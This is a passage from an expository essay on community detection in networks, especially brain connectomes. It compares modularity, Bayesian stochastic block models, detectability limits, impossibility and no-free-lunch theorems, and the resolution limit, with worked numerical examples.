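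P(A | b, p) = Π p(bᵢ, bⱼ) × Π [1 − p(bᵢ, bⱼ)]

where the first product runs over all connected pairs of nodes and the second over all unconnected pairs. This is the likelihood, the probability that the model would produce exactly this network.

If connection probabilities are higher within groups than between them, the groups are modules in the usual sense. The model also covers groups whose members connect mainly to other groups, and dense cores with sparse surroundings. Betzel and colleagues found both of these structures in connectomes, but maximising Q cannot find either.

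Inference runs the model backwards. The network is known and the partition is not, so Peixoto (2017), in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, applies Bayes' rule:

P(b | A) = P(A | b) P(b) / P(A)

P(b) is the prior, the probability of a partition before seeing the edges. P(A | b) is the likelihood averaged over all possible values of the edge probabilities, which are also unknown. P(A) is the same for every partition and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(b | A) is the posterior, the probability of each partition given the edges.

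The seemingly neutral prior that makes all partitions equally probable favors a number of groups comparable to the number of nodes, N, because there are far more partitions into many groups than into few. Peixoto's prior instead makes every number of groups from 1 to N equally probable, then every set of group sizes for that number, and then every way of assigning the nodes to groups of those sizes.

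There is another way to read the posterior. Suppose one person has to send the network to another in as few bits as possible, and may describe a partition first if this makes the edges cheaper to describe. An event of probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so the whole message has length

Σ = −log₂ P(b) − log₂ P(A | b)

and the most probable partition is the one with the shortest message. Dividing the network into more groups usually makes the edges cheaper to describe and the partition more expensive, and a division is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs.

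This can be worked out by hand for the two triangles joined by an edge. The calculation assumes that every edge probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. For the partition into two triangles, the prior is 1/6 for having two groups, times 1/5 for the sizes three and three, times 1/10 for the right nodes being together, which makes 1/300, or 8.2 bits. Three nodes can have zero to three edges between them, and each number is equally likely, so each full triangle has a probability of 1/4. There can be zero to nine edges between the triangles, and the single edge can be in any of nine places, so its probability is 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90. The likelihood is then 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/90 = 1/1,440, or 10.5 bits. Adding the 8.2 bits for the prior gives a message length of 18.7 bits. The table compares this with other partitions, and with the same calculation for two cliques of five nodes joined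 by an edge.

| | Two triangles | Two five-node cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Message length, all nodes in one group | 19.2 bits | 50.6 bits |
| Message length, one group per triangle or clique | 18.7 bits | 29.7 bits |
| Message length, each node on its own | 17.6 bits | 48.3 bits |
| Q with one group per triangle or clique | 0.357 | 0.452 |

Putting each node in its own group amounts to recording, for every pair of nodes, whether an edge connects them. For the triangles this is the shortest of the three descriptions, so six nodes are too few to show two modules, though a somewhat different prior could change the order. For the cliques, the description with two groups is almost 19 bits shorter than the next best, which makes two groups several hundred thousand times as probable. Q is only slightly higher for the cliques than for the triangles because it measures how strongly the edges concentrate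 within groups, not how much evidence there is for the groups.

The analyst can infer the number of groups from the data, either by taking the number in the most probable partition or by adding up the posterior probabilities of all partitions with each number of groups. In a large random network, the inferred number will almost certainly be one, because by a theorem of information theory random data cannot be compressed below a certain length, and extra groups would only lengthen the description of the network.

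For larger networks, researchers usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm proposes random moves of nodes between groups and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that makes it visit every partition, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. Peixoto tested a related procedure, which looks for the most probable partition, on 38 networks and found that it scales with network size much as the Leiden algorithm does, but is slower by a roughly constant factor.

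The plain model gives all nodes in a group the same expected degree, so it can fit a network with a few hubs well by putting the hubs in their own group. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, fitted it to the karate club with two groups and got two solutions. One was the known split of the club into two factions. The other separated members with many friends from members with few, and it had the higher likelihood. The degree-corrected block model avoids this problem by letting each node have its own expected degree. The expected number of edges between two nodes is then the number expected under modularity's null model, multiplied by a factor ω that depends only on their groups.

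### Modularity as a special case

Modularity and the block model are more closely related than the contrast between description and inference suggests. Newman, in *Community detection in networks*, considers a restricted degree-corrected model in which ω has just two values, ω_in for nodes in the same group and ω_out for nodes in different groups. The logarithm of its likelihood turns out to be a constant times Q(γ) plus another constant, with

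γ = (ω_in − ω_out) / (ln ω_in − ln ω_out)

If one knows ω_in and ω_out, and ω_in is larger, the partition with the highest Q(γ) is therefore the one with the highest likelihood. This seems to give each network a correct value of γ, which analysts otherwise had to choose themselves.

The two ω values are unknown in practice, so Newman estimates them iteratively. He starts with some γ, maximises Q(γ), computes both ω values from the resulting partition, uses them to get a new γ, and repeats until γ stops changing. Starting from γ = 3 on the two triangles, the first partition has four groups. It gives a γ of 1.04, at which the best partition is the two triangles. This partition has ω_in = 1.71 and ω_out = 0.29, so γ becomes 0.80 and stays there. For real networks Newman obtained values from 0.59 to 3.63, including 0.78 for the karate club, 2.27 for the schedule of American college football and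 3.63 for a network of e-mails. The usual setting of γ = 1 is right only by coincidence. For two groups with equal total degrees the formula always gives a γ below 1, and the four networks that Newman divided into two groups all had values between 0.59 and 0.78.

Peixoto denies that this makes modularity an inferential method. Any score for partitions can be turned into the likelihood of some model, so an equivalence proves little unless the model's assumptions are plausible. Here the assumptions are restrictive. All groups must have the same ω_in, and for the restricted model's likelihood to agree with Q(γ) when its parameters are fitted properly, all groups must also have the same total degree. In simulated networks with ten groups, Peixoto found that the two methods did equally well when the groups were equal in size, but not when their sizes differed.

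The number of groups is a further difficulty. Newman's γ values for most of the real networks depend on the generally accepted number of groups, so they cannot also be evidence for that number. Maximum likelihood also does not protect against overfitting. It picks the partition that fits best, with no penalty for extra groups, and implicitly treats all partitions as equally probable beforehand, which favours a very large number of groups. An exact equivalence between modularity maximisation and maximum likelihood would therefore show only that both have this fault. To correct it, Peixoto keeps the restricted model but averages over its unknown parameters, and the resulting formula no longer resembles Q.

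The disagreement is smaller than Peixoto's tone suggests. Newman also concludes that modularity assumes all groups are statistically similar, and that fitting the likelihood directly should in principle give better results.

### Modules that exist but cannot be detected

In a simulated network, the analyst knows the true groups because the network was generated from them. Decelle and colleagues showed that when such a network is large and sparse, sometimes no algorithm can recover the groups, even roughly, although edges are more common within groups than between them.

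Take q groups of equal size in a network of N nodes with average degree c. Let an edge have probability c_in/N within a group and c_out/N between groups. The groups are detectable in reasonable time if

|c_in − c_out| > q√c

With two groups and an average degree of 4, the difference between c_in and c_out has to exceed 4. Since they must add up to 8, c_in has to be above 6 and c_out below 2, so nodes have, on average, more than three of their four edges within their own group. If they average only 2.8 inside and 1.2 outside, two nodes in the same group are still more than twice as likely to share an edge as two nodes in different groups. The groups are real in the model, but in a large network no algorithm can assign nodes to them better than by guessing, because the network is statistically almost the same as a random one.

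The formula comes from tracking how information about group membership spreads through the network. Slight evidence about which group a node's neighbour belongs to is also evidence about the node itself, but weaker by a factor λ = (c_in − c_out)/(qc). Over d steps the factor is λᵈ. About cᵈ nodes lie at that distance, and their evidence is independent, so the variance of their combined effect is proportional to cᵈλ²ᵈ, or (cλ²)ᵈ. Weak evidence about the groups therefore builds up across the network if cλ² is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1.

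Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, applied this to a standard benchmark with four groups and an average degree of 16. They found that algorithms can succeed only when nodes have more than 7 of their 16 edges inside their own group. Researchers had expected anything above 4, the number expected by chance, to be enough, and had blamed the algorithms when they failed. With more than four groups, there can also be a narrow range in which the network contains enough information to find the groups but, Decelle and colleagues believe, no fast algorithm can find them.

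Their derivation used methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. Mossel, Neeman and Sly later proved the threshold for two groups (cited in *Detectability of hierarchical communities in networks*, 2020).

More edges make detection much easier. With two groups and an average degree of 100, nodes need only slightly more than 55 edges inside their own group on average. Missing data make detection harder. If nodes have an average of 8 edges, 5.75 of them inside their group, two groups are detectable. If a scan misses half of the edges at random, an average of 4 remain, 2.875 of them inside the group, and the groups become undetectable. An inferential method may therefore report a single group because there are no modules or because the data are too sparse to show them. The exact threshold holds only for very large networks with equal groups and no other information about the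 nodes. Anatomy or gene expression could reveal groups that the edges alone do not.

### If the model is wrong

The block model assumes that, once the groups are fixed, each edge forms independently of the others. But whether two real neurons connect depends on distance, cell type and the order in which they grew, so it seems strange to infer a brain's modules from a process that certainly did not produce the brain.

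Peixoto replies that a model can be useful without being true. A histogram describes data as a row of flat steps, and it gives a good picture of a smooth distribution even though the distribution has no steps. Similarly, if the chance of an edge depends on distance, the block model will divide the space into regions, which is a rough but informative account of the real process. Refusing to use a model does not help, because descriptive methods also make assumptions but leave them hidden. For the same reason, Peixoto rejects the argument from "no-free-lunch" theorems that all methods are equally good. Anyone with a more realistic model can compare its message length with the block model's and keep the model with the shorter one.

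Some evidence for this view also does not depend on accepting the statistical model. It comes from hiding some of a network's edges and testing how well each method predicts them. Peixoto cites a study of 572 networks by Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset, in which inferential methods tended to do better than descriptive ones, although some descriptive methods did better on a minority of networks.

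The comparison with histograms is a good defence of the model, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to count modules. A histogram of a population's heights can have twelve bars without the population having twelve parts, and more data would justify more and narrower bars. If a brain's connections depend smoothly on distance, the groups in the best-fitting block model are like these bars. They are statistically justified and predict missing edges, but their number depends on the amount of data as well as on the brain. To show that the groups are more than bars, one would have to compare the block model with a model based on distance and find that the groups still shorten the message.

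### If the posterior is spread out

Even with the right model, the true partition may not stand out. When the data come from a block model with known parameters, the posterior is spread almost evenly over the true partition and all others with the same group sizes and the same numbers of edges within and between groups. Decelle and colleagues point out that nobody could distinguish the true partition from a typical posterior sample. They therefore recommend computing the probability that each node belongs to each group, and assigning the node to its most probable group. On average, this places more nodes correctly than choosing the single most probable partition.

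If the model and its parameters are right, two partitions drawn from the posterior agree with each other about as well as either agrees with the true partition. An analyst can therefore use the spread of the posterior to estimate how accurate the result is without knowing the true partition, which no value of Q makes possible. If the model is wrong, this estimate may be unreliable.

A posterior distribution over partitions is harder to report than a single partition. *Spatial Guilds in the Serengeti Food Web* (2010) used a Bayesian model of which species eat which, obtained an extremely large number of different partitions, and combined them into a consensus. *Bayesian Testing for Exogenous Partition Structures in Stochastic Block Models* (2020) describes a summary that keeps the uncertainty. The summary consists of the partition with the smallest average variation of information from all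 the others and a "credible ball" around it, which is the set of partitions within a certain distance that together hold, for example, 95% of the posterior probability.

This works well if the plausible partitions are all similar. If they form several clusters that are far apart, a partition in the middle may resemble none of them. *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus Between Network Partitions* (Peixoto, 2021) deals with this case. Peixoto explains elsewhere that agreement and disagreement among the sampled partitions can reveal how many coherent hypotheses the data support. Each hypothesis has a posterior probability, so one can rank them, whereas partitions with nearly equal Q have no such ranking. Many competing hypotheses are a sign that the model fits badly.

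Ranking hypotheses by probability does not always produce a clear winner. If one hypothesis has eight modules and a probability of 0.55, and another has eleven and a probability of 0.45, the data do not settle how many modules there are. Broader features of a network can be more stable. *Mesoscale structures in signed networks* (2025) fitted two versions of the block model to networks with positive and negative edges, and compared the dominant type of structure in a consensus partition with the dominant type across samples from the posterior. The types matched in 96% of cases for one version and 92% for the other. But partitions with the same type of structure can still differ in the number of groups and in which nodes belong to them.

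## The view that the right division depends on the question

Peixoto accepts that a chip designer can divide a circuit in whatever way leaves few wires between the blocks, without asking how the circuit arose. Pluralists go further and hold that, in every use of community detection, the right division depends on what it is for. Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues (2016) set out this position in *The many facets of community detection in complex networks*. They treat community detection as an umbrella term for several problems and conclude that "the same network might have multiple valid partitions", depending on the question.

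### Four aims

One of the earliest aims comes from circuit design, where engineers wanted to divide components into a fixed number of groups of about equal size, with as few wires as possible between the groups. A typical score is the ratio cut, which is the number of edges leaving each group divided by the number of nodes in it, summed over all groups. Lower scores are better. The normalized cut that Filan and colleagues apply to neural networks belongs to the same family. Neither score requires a group to be densely connected inside, so half of a large grid makes a good group because few edges leave it.

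A second aim is to find groups that are densely connected inside, whatever their number and sizes. Newman and Girvan proposed modularity for this purpose. Conductance is a similar score for a single group. It is the total weight of the edges that leave the group, divided by the total degree of the group or of the rest of the network, whichever is smaller. An analyst can use it to look for the module around one neuron without dividing the whole brain.

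The stochastic block model serves a third aim, grouping nodes that have the same chances of connecting to the others. It can separate buyers from sellers, for example, even though all edges run between the two groups.

The fourth aim, which Infomap serves, concerns movement through the network. Schaub and colleagues give the example of US air traffic. Las Vegas and Atlanta are both hubs, but passengers tend to end their journeys in Las Vegas and change planes in Atlanta. This difference is visible in passengers' itineraries but not in a map of routes.

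Two of these aims conflict even in a ring of four nodes, a, b, c and d, where a connects to b, b to c, c to d and d to a. To split the ring into equal halves while cutting the fewest edges, it is best to keep neighbours together, as in {a, b} and {c, d}, which cuts two edges. Pairing opposite corners, {a, c} and {b, d}, cuts all four edges and is the worst split. But it is the best division for the block model, because every node connects to both members of the other group and to nobody in its own, so the groups predict every edge exactly. The division into neighbours gives this network a probability of only 1/16, even with the best-fitting edge probabilities.

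The aims overlap a good deal on simple networks without directions or weights, where modularity can be treated as a special case of the block model or as a description of a random walk. Schaub and colleagues warn that this overlap breaks down for directed and weighted networks and for more complex dynamics. Synapses have a direction and a strength, so connectomes are among the networks where the choice of aim should matter most.

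### Three divisions of a karate club

The standard illustration is a university karate club that the anthropologist Wayne Zachary studied from 1970 to 1972. The usual version of the network has 34 members and 78 friendships. During the study, the instructor and the club's president fell out over the price of lessons, and the club split into two factions of 17. The table gives the modularity of this split and other divisions, calculated from the list of friendships.

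| Division of the club | Friendships inside groups | Expected share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factions, as members finally joined them | 67 of 78 | 0.501 | 0.358 |
| The same, with person 9 on the president's side | 68 of 78 | 0.500 | 0.371 |
| Four groups (the maximum of Q) | 57 of 78 | 0.311 | 0.420 |
| The five best-connected members and the other 29 | 24 of 78 | 0.516 | −0.208 |

The factions answer the historical question of who went with whom. Zachary also tried to predict this from the network by looking for the weakest cut between the instructor and the president. The prediction was right for everyone except person 9, who had more ties to the president's side but joined the instructor. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, repeat the reason, which a network of friendships cannot show. Person 9 supported the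 president but was two weeks away from a black belt exam, and would have had to start again as a novice under a new teacher.

The four groups are the answer to a different question, namely which circles have more internal friendships than their members' popularity would predict. One circle consists of five people whose only friend outside it is the instructor. Merging the four groups in pairs gives exactly the second row of the table, so the two-group and four-group divisions share the main line of conflict and differ only in how finely they divide each side.

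The division in the last row cuts across both. It puts the instructor, the president and three other popular members in one group and everyone else in the other. Its adjusted Rand index with the factions is −0.01, about what two unrelated divisions would get. It is a bad answer to the question of who forms a close circle, since its Q is lower than that of leaving the club undivided. Yet under the simple block model, again with the best-fitting edge probabilities, it makes the observed friendships about 200 million times as likely as the factions do. It answers the question of which members have similar patterns of connection, and shows that the club had a few leaders and many followers.

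Researchers disagree about whether this result is a mistake. Karrer and Newman, in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks* (2010), write that the simple model fails to find the factions, and they offer the degree-corrected model as a remedy. *Community detection for interaction networks* (2015) calls "failed" unfair because the split into well-connected and poorly connected members has a clear meaning in terms of the model. Statistics does not settle the matter for a club this small. *Model Selection for Degree-corrected Block Models* (2012) finds decisive evidence for degree correction in a network of 1,222 political blogs but unclear evidence in the karate club.

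The reply seems right, and there is no need to choose one division. *Dynamic degree-corrected blockmodels for social networks* (2017) groups the members once by community and once by popularity, and both groupings describe the same 34 people. It also cites Bickel and Chen, who got subdivisions of the factions when they gave the simple model four groups instead of two, so the number of groups an analyst asks for is also part of the question.

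### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered methods that partition a set of points using the distance between each pair. He showed that no such method can meet three plausible requirements at once, which counts against a neutral standard that any good method must meet, whatever its purpose.

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition. It should not matter whether the distances are in miles or kilometres.
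- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- Consistency: if one shortens distances within the groups that the method returned and lengthens distances between them, the method returns the same groups again.

Suppose a method meets all three conditions. By richness, some set of distances makes it put every point in its own group. All the distances are then between groups, so by consistency, lengthening them until they all equal the longest doesn't change the partition. Also by richness, another set of distances makes the method put all the points in one group. All the distances are then within a group, so by consistency, shortening them until they all equal the shortest doesn't change the partition either. But the two resulting sets of equal distances differ only in scale, so by scale invariance the method must return the same partition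 for both, which contradicts the earlier steps.

Kleinberg's consistency condition is the weak point. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, give an example with six clear clusters. Shortening the distances within clusters and lengthening those between them can turn the six into three well-separated pairs. The six-cluster partition is no worse than before, but three groups now describe the data better. The intuition behind consistency is only that such changes should not make a partition worse, whereas Kleinberg's version also requires that no other partition become better than it.

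Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the requirements to scores instead of methods. A consistent change must not lower a partition's score, but another partition's score may rise further. They show that such scores exist. One uses a representative point for each group. It is the average, over all other points, of the distance to the nearest representative divided by the distance to the second nearest, and a lower average means a better partition.

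Their escape also depends on requiring richness only for nontrivial partitions, which excludes the two that produced the contradiction above. Browet, Hendrickx and Sarlette (2016), in *Incompatibility boundaries for properties of community partitions*, think it depends mainly on excluding the partition into single nodes. They prove that a similar impossibility holds for scores, even with a much weaker form of consistency, if that partition must be able to get the best score and small changes in the data can cause only small changes in the score.

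Kleinberg's theorem assumes a distance between every two points, but most pairs of neurons have no connection. *Community detection in graphs* (Fortunato, 2009) concludes that the theorem therefore does not extend to graphs. *Axioms for graph clustering quality functions* (Van Laarhoven and Marchiori, 2013) gives a method that meets all three of Kleinberg's requirements on graphs, which is to put two nodes in the same group whenever a chain of edges links them. Kleinberg's proof fails here because rescaling cannot turn a missing edge into a real one. The method is of little use, however, since most real networks form one large connected piece, and a single edge of negligible weight can merge two groups. Van Laarhoven and Marchiori rule it out by requiring continuity, and Browet and colleagues get their impossibility result for graphs under the same condition.

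The theorem and its successors support pluralism less than the word "impossibility" suggests. Few people need a method that can put every neuron in its own group, and without that demand the other requirements are compatible, but too many scores then meet them. Browet and colleagues constructed some of these scores and found that only certain settings gave sensible results on test networks.

The requirements are still useful for examining a particular score. Van Laarhoven and Marchiori show that modularity can fall when the edges inside groups become stronger. In the example of two triangles joined by an edge, if the three edges of one triangle become ten times as strong, that triangle is a clearer group, but Q drops from 0.357 to 0.155. The strong triangle now has most of the network's total degree, so most of the edge weight would fall inside it on average even under the null model.

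### Node labels are not ground truth

Another possible neutral standard is what people already know about the nodes. Researchers have often treated the karate club's factions as the ground truth that a good algorithm should recover. Peel and colleagues object that such labels are more data about the nodes. If Zachary had recorded the club's officers but not its factions, the simple block model would have looked better than the degree-corrected one, although the friendships would have been the same.

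When modules fail to match the labels, the algorithm may be bad, the labels may be unrelated to the edges or reflect a different aspect of them than the modules do, or the network may have no detectable groups. Peel and colleagues devised a test for whether labels are relevant. It divides the nodes by label, measures how many bits a block model needs to record the edges given that division, and repeats this with shuffled labels. For friendships among the lawyers of one firm, recording the edges took significantly fewer bits with four of the five attributes than with shuffled labels. The exception was law school. The four attributes divide the firm differently, so they cannot all be its one correct division.

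Labels can also lead researchers to stop looking for finer divisions too early. Many wanted their algorithms to recover the split between liberal and conservative political blogs, but Peel and colleagues point to evidence that both groups have substantial subdivisions.

If the right division depends on the question, a good match between brain modules and known functions or circuits is still evidence that the two are related, because irrelevant labels rarely fit by accident, but a poor match is much harder to interpret. When modules in the fly larva's connectome do not exactly follow the boundaries of two known circuits, the method may be at fault, or the wiring may follow a different principle from the one anatomists used to draw those boundaries.

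### No free lunch

Peel and colleagues also prove two theorems. The first is that a network alone never determines its ground truth, because different processes, each with its own true groups, can produce the same edges. This is correct but weak, because the possible processes need not be equally probable. The two joined triangles could have come from a process with two groups or from one with no groups, just as a footprint could have come from a boot or from someone carving the ground.

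The second is a "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods have the same average accuracy across every possible pairing of a network with a true partition of its nodes. This holds when accuracy is measured by adjusted mutual information, which corrects for agreement by chance. Six nodes, for example, can be partitioned in 203 ways, so the network of two joined triangles appears in 203 pairs, each with a different correct answer. An algorithm that returns the two triangles is exactly right for one pair and wrong to some degree for the other 202, and the same is true of an algorithm that returns any other partition.

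Peel and colleagues infer that no method is best for every network, and that a method that performs better on some networks must perform worse on others. They add that one method can be the best for a restricted class of problems, such as gene regulatory networks.

Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, accept the theorem but argue that it has little to do with real problems. In nearly all of the pairs of networks and "true" groups, the edges are random and unrelated to the groups. No method can do better than guessing on these pairs, so all methods do equally badly and there is no trade-off between them. Real networks are not an even sample of all possible ones. Peixoto (2021), in *No free lunch in community detection?*, adds that the theorem's setting is incompatible with Occam's razor, the preference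 for simpler explanations.

Peixoto and Kirkley also tested whether versatility makes a method less accurate. Since any score can be turned into a probabilistic model, they could calculate a message length for modularity and Infomap as well as for block models. On artificial networks drawn from modularity's own model, both modularity and a nested block model, which sorts groups into larger groups, recovered the true partition perfectly. On networks drawn from the nested model, modularity's accuracy tended to zero, while the nested model did much better.

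They then compared the methods on 509 real networks. The best block model gave a shorter message than the degree-corrected version of modularity in 96% of them, and in many cases modularity and Infomap did worse than a model with no groups. The exceptions were mostly small or very sparse networks, where the methods tended to agree. For the American college football network, Infomap gave the shorter message, but its partition had a similarity of 0.94 with the block model's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

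These results refute the idea that all methods are equally good on the networks people study. They are weaker evidence against pluralism, because message length only measures how well a division captures the regularities in the edges, and people also divide networks for other purposes. Someone assigning tasks to processors, for example, wants balanced groups with little traffic between them, and a shorter message doesn't help with that. Peixoto and Kirkley acknowledge this at the outset, writing that a good simplification of a network depends on its objective, "of which there can be many".

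### Whether dependence on a question makes the answer less objective

The right division can depend on the question and still be objective. The distance from London to Edinburgh depends on whether one means by road or by air, but both distances are facts. Likewise, whichever question one is interested in, no division of the karate club has a higher Q than the four-group division, and 17 people left with the instructor.

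Many disagreements also remain under pluralism. If two runs of the Louvain algorithm at the same setting return partitions with different scores, at most one can be the best, because both are answers to the same question.

Even a fixed question can have more than one answer. The ring of four nodes can be divided equally well into the neighbouring pairs {a, b} and {c, d} or into {b, c} and {d, a}. Other questions are incomplete until the analyst specifies something more, such as a value for γ.

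A more serious worry is that the question may need too much detail. Schaub and colleagues note that each of their four aims involves further choices, such as which block model to fit or how to balance the groups. If the question has to specify all of these, it becomes "What does this algorithm return at these settings?", and the answer is a fact mainly about the algorithm. Dependence on a question is harmless only when one can state the question, and see why it matters, without mentioning a method. "Who will side with the president?" and "Which links should a city close to contain an epidemic?" both meet this condition.

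The question "Which parts of this brain perform a function of their own?" also passes. Pluralists have no reason to deny that it has a correct answer. But it differs from all four aims, and a division that is best by the standard of one of those aims answers it only if the edges happen to follow the functions.

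## Does any level of detail have priority?

Counting a network's modules requires choosing a level of detail, which in modularity depends on γ. If one level had priority, a realist could take the count at that level as the number of modules. The natural candidate is γ = 1, which gives the score Newman and Girvan proposed. But which groups count as modules at γ = 1 depends on the size of the rest of the network, and attempts to fix this have not singled out another level.

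### Why modularity merges small modules

By the formula for ΔQ that the Louvain algorithm uses, merging two modules with eᵢⱼ edges between them raises Q whenever

eᵢⱼ > dᵢdⱼ/2m

The right-hand side is the number of edges expected between the two modules under the null model. Only their total degrees appear in it, so it makes no difference whether each module is a clique or only loosely connected.

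Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that modularity has a resolution limit. In a large enough unweighted network, merging two small modules raises Q even if only one edge connects them. As a network grows, m increases while the degrees of the two modules stay the same, so the expected number of edges between them eventually falls below one, and a single edge is enough to exceed it.

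Suppose two modules have l internal edges each, one edge between them, and one edge each to the rest of the network. Each has a total degree of 2l + 2, and merging them raises Q if l + 1 is less than √(m/2). In the brain networks of Meunier and colleagues, which had m = 8,000 edges, √(m/2) is about 63. So two groups of 11 brain regions, each with all 55 possible internal edges, would score higher as one module if a single edge connected them. More edges between the modules raise the limit on l, up to a quarter of all the edges in the network. *Community detection in graphs* calls modularity extremely sensitive to individual connections, which is a concern for networks built from brain scans, where some edges are errors.

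With 24 cliques, the ring of five-node cliques from Good and colleagues illustrates the limit. Each clique has 10 internal edges and a total degree of 22, and the whole ring has 264 edges. The expected number of edges between two neighbouring cliques is 22 × 22/528 ≈ 0.917. The actual number is 1, so merging them raises Q.

| Partition of the ring | Share of edges inside | Expected share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
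| 24 single cliques | 0.909 | 0.042 | 0.8674 |
| 12 pairs of neighbours | 0.955 | 0.083 | 0.8712 |
| 8 groups of three | 0.970 | 0.125 | 0.8447 |

Raising γ from 1 to 1.1 increases the expected number of edges to 1.008, slightly more than the one edge that exists. The best partition then makes each of the 24 cliques its own module, which doubles the number of modules.

Raising γ moves the resolution limit but doesn't remove it. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2007) showed in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that the limit persists for any fixed γ and any null model. In a network of N nodes, the smallest modules that stay separate have roughly √(N/γ) nodes, so γ has to quadruple to halve their size. In one of their examples, maximising Q at γ = 1 keeps four groups of ten nodes separate. After they attached a clique of 60 nodes to this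 network by a single edge, merging the four groups into one gave a higher Q, although no edge among them had changed. This is hard for a realist to accept, because whether two groups of neurons are separate parts of a brain should not depend on whether the scan also covered the cerebellum.

Good and colleagues trace the problem to the null model's assumption that an edge leaving a module can end anywhere in the network. Under this assumption, the larger the network, the less likely the edge is to end in a particular neighbour. In the ring, however, a clique's two outgoing edges end in its two neighbours no matter how many other cliques there are. To show that this mismatch is the cause, they built a second network from the same cliques, in which each clique's total outgoing weight is still 2 but is spread evenly over all the other cliques. With 24 cliques, the weight between any two is 2/23,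 or 0.087, far below the expected 0.917. Merging cliques in this network lowers Q however many there are. The cliques have the same internal edges and total degrees in both networks, yet only the ring has a resolution limit. Brains are more like the ring, since neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons.

Fortunato and Barthélemy also looked for hidden modules in real networks by maximising modularity again within each module. The nervous system of *C. elegans* went from 4 modules to 15, an electronic circuit from 11 to 70, and the gene regulation network of yeast from 9 to 57. In a network of 409,687 Amazon products, they estimated that over 95% of the 1,684 known modules were small enough to be mergers of smaller ones. All the smaller groups they found had more internal edges than expected by chance, which is modularity's criterion for a module, so the partition with the highest Q can merge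 groups that each meet this criterion. But chance clusters in a random network meet it too, so the result is weak evidence that the worm has 15 modules.

### Partitions that last over a range of γ

A common response is to maximise Q(γ) for many values of γ and keep the partitions that remain best over a wide range. This works well on the ring. With k cliques of five nodes, pairs are best from γ = k/66 to k/22, a threefold range. Single cliques are best from k/22 until γ is close to k, about a twentyfold range. These ratios are the same for every k, so the size of the network no longer affects which partition stays best over the widest range.

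In *Analysis of the structure of complex networks at different resolution levels*, Arenas, Fernández and Gómez use a variant of modularity that gives every node an extra edge to itself with weight r. A larger r gives smaller modules. In the karate club network, with friendships weighted by strength, the partition that lasted longest as r changed was the two clubs that formed after the dispute. In a network of 62 dolphins, it was the two groups into which the animals later split, while ordinary modularity gave five groups. The method also found both levels of an artificial network with four groups of 64 nodes, each made up of four groups of 16. In another artificial network, the levels of 5 and 25 modules both lasted for some time, but the longest-lasting partition had 26 modules, which were the 25 small ones plus the main hub on its own. There is no obvious reason to give that partition priority.

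Looking for one long stable range of γ can also hide structure. *Multi-scale detection of hierarchical community architecture in structural and functional brain networks* (2017) builds a network with nested groups of 3, 9 and 27 nodes. An analyst using this approach would probably choose γ between 9 and 15 and miss the rest of the nesting. The paper's method instead follows each module as it branches into smaller ones at higher γ.

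Other criteria for choosing a level also favour some partitions over others. Martinez Armas (2025), in *Hierarchical community detection via maximum entropy partitions and the renormalization group*, starts from a tree of possible partitions and selects levels at which the modules are numerous and fairly equal in size, with a penalty for having too many. In a network of contacts among 327 high-school students, the method selected partitions into 60, 9 and 3 groups. The nine groups matched the students' classes almost perfectly. The school had four specialisations, and the tree contained a partition into four groups, but the method selected the partition into three because its groups were more equal in size.

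Arenas and colleagues reasonably ask why, if such a criterion can identify the best level, we don't maximise it in the first place. A rule for choosing γ is another definition of a good partition, so it needs a justification just as modularity does.

An analyst can also limit the size of modules directly. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) recovers all the cliques in a ring of 50 cliques at γ = 1 by allowing only modules of two to eight nodes. Without this restriction, its search succeeded only for γ between 5 and 40, although in theory a γ slightly above 2.3 is enough. The restriction works because the analyst already knows roughly how large the modules are, which analysts rarely know for a brain.

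### The Constant Potts Model

If the null model causes the resolution limit, one remedy is to do without it. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, propose the Constant Potts Model, which compares the edges in a group with a fixed density. In a form equivalent to theirs, the score is

Σ [eᵢ − γnᵢ(nᵢ − 1)/2]

where nᵢ is the number of nodes in group i, so that nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among them. Merging two groups raises the score if the density of edges between them, meaning the share of possible edges that exist, is greater than γ. Between neighbouring five-node cliques there are 25 possible edges and one actual edge, a density of 0.04. The cliques therefore stay separate whenever γ is above 0.04, whether the ring contains 24 of them or 24 million.

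Traag and colleagues define a score as free of the resolution limit if any selection of modules from any network's best partition is also the best partition of the smaller network containing only those modules. Modularity does not meet this condition. At γ = 1, the partition with the highest modularity groups the cliques in the ring of 24 into pairs, but when one pair is cut out as its own network, Q is 0.452 with the two cliques apart and 0 with them together.

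The Constant Potts Model passes because each group's contribution depends only on its own nodes and edges. If the smaller network had a better partition, putting it back into the full network would improve the total score, so the original partition would not have been the best. Traag and colleagues show that scores of this general type can pass in almost no other way, hence the "narrow scope" in their title. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) still uses their definition.

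The Constant Potts Model is "resolution-limit-free" in that its mergers do not depend on the size of the network, but they still depend on γ. It merges cliques into pairs below γ = 0.04 and into threes below 0.013. Traag and colleagues leave the choice of γ open. In their tests, they calculated it from the known modules. When ordinary modularity was also tuned using the known modules, it did about as well as the new model, and better in the hardest cases. Results were much worse when they instead set γ to the average density of the whole network. They attribute the good results to the right choice of γ rather than to freedom from the resolution limit.

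A density threshold has a plain meaning, which γ in modularity lacks. One can ask, without mentioning an algorithm, which groups are more than 4% connected inside and less than 4% connected to one another. But nothing in the network determines whether the threshold should be 4% or 1%.

### Consensus across many levels

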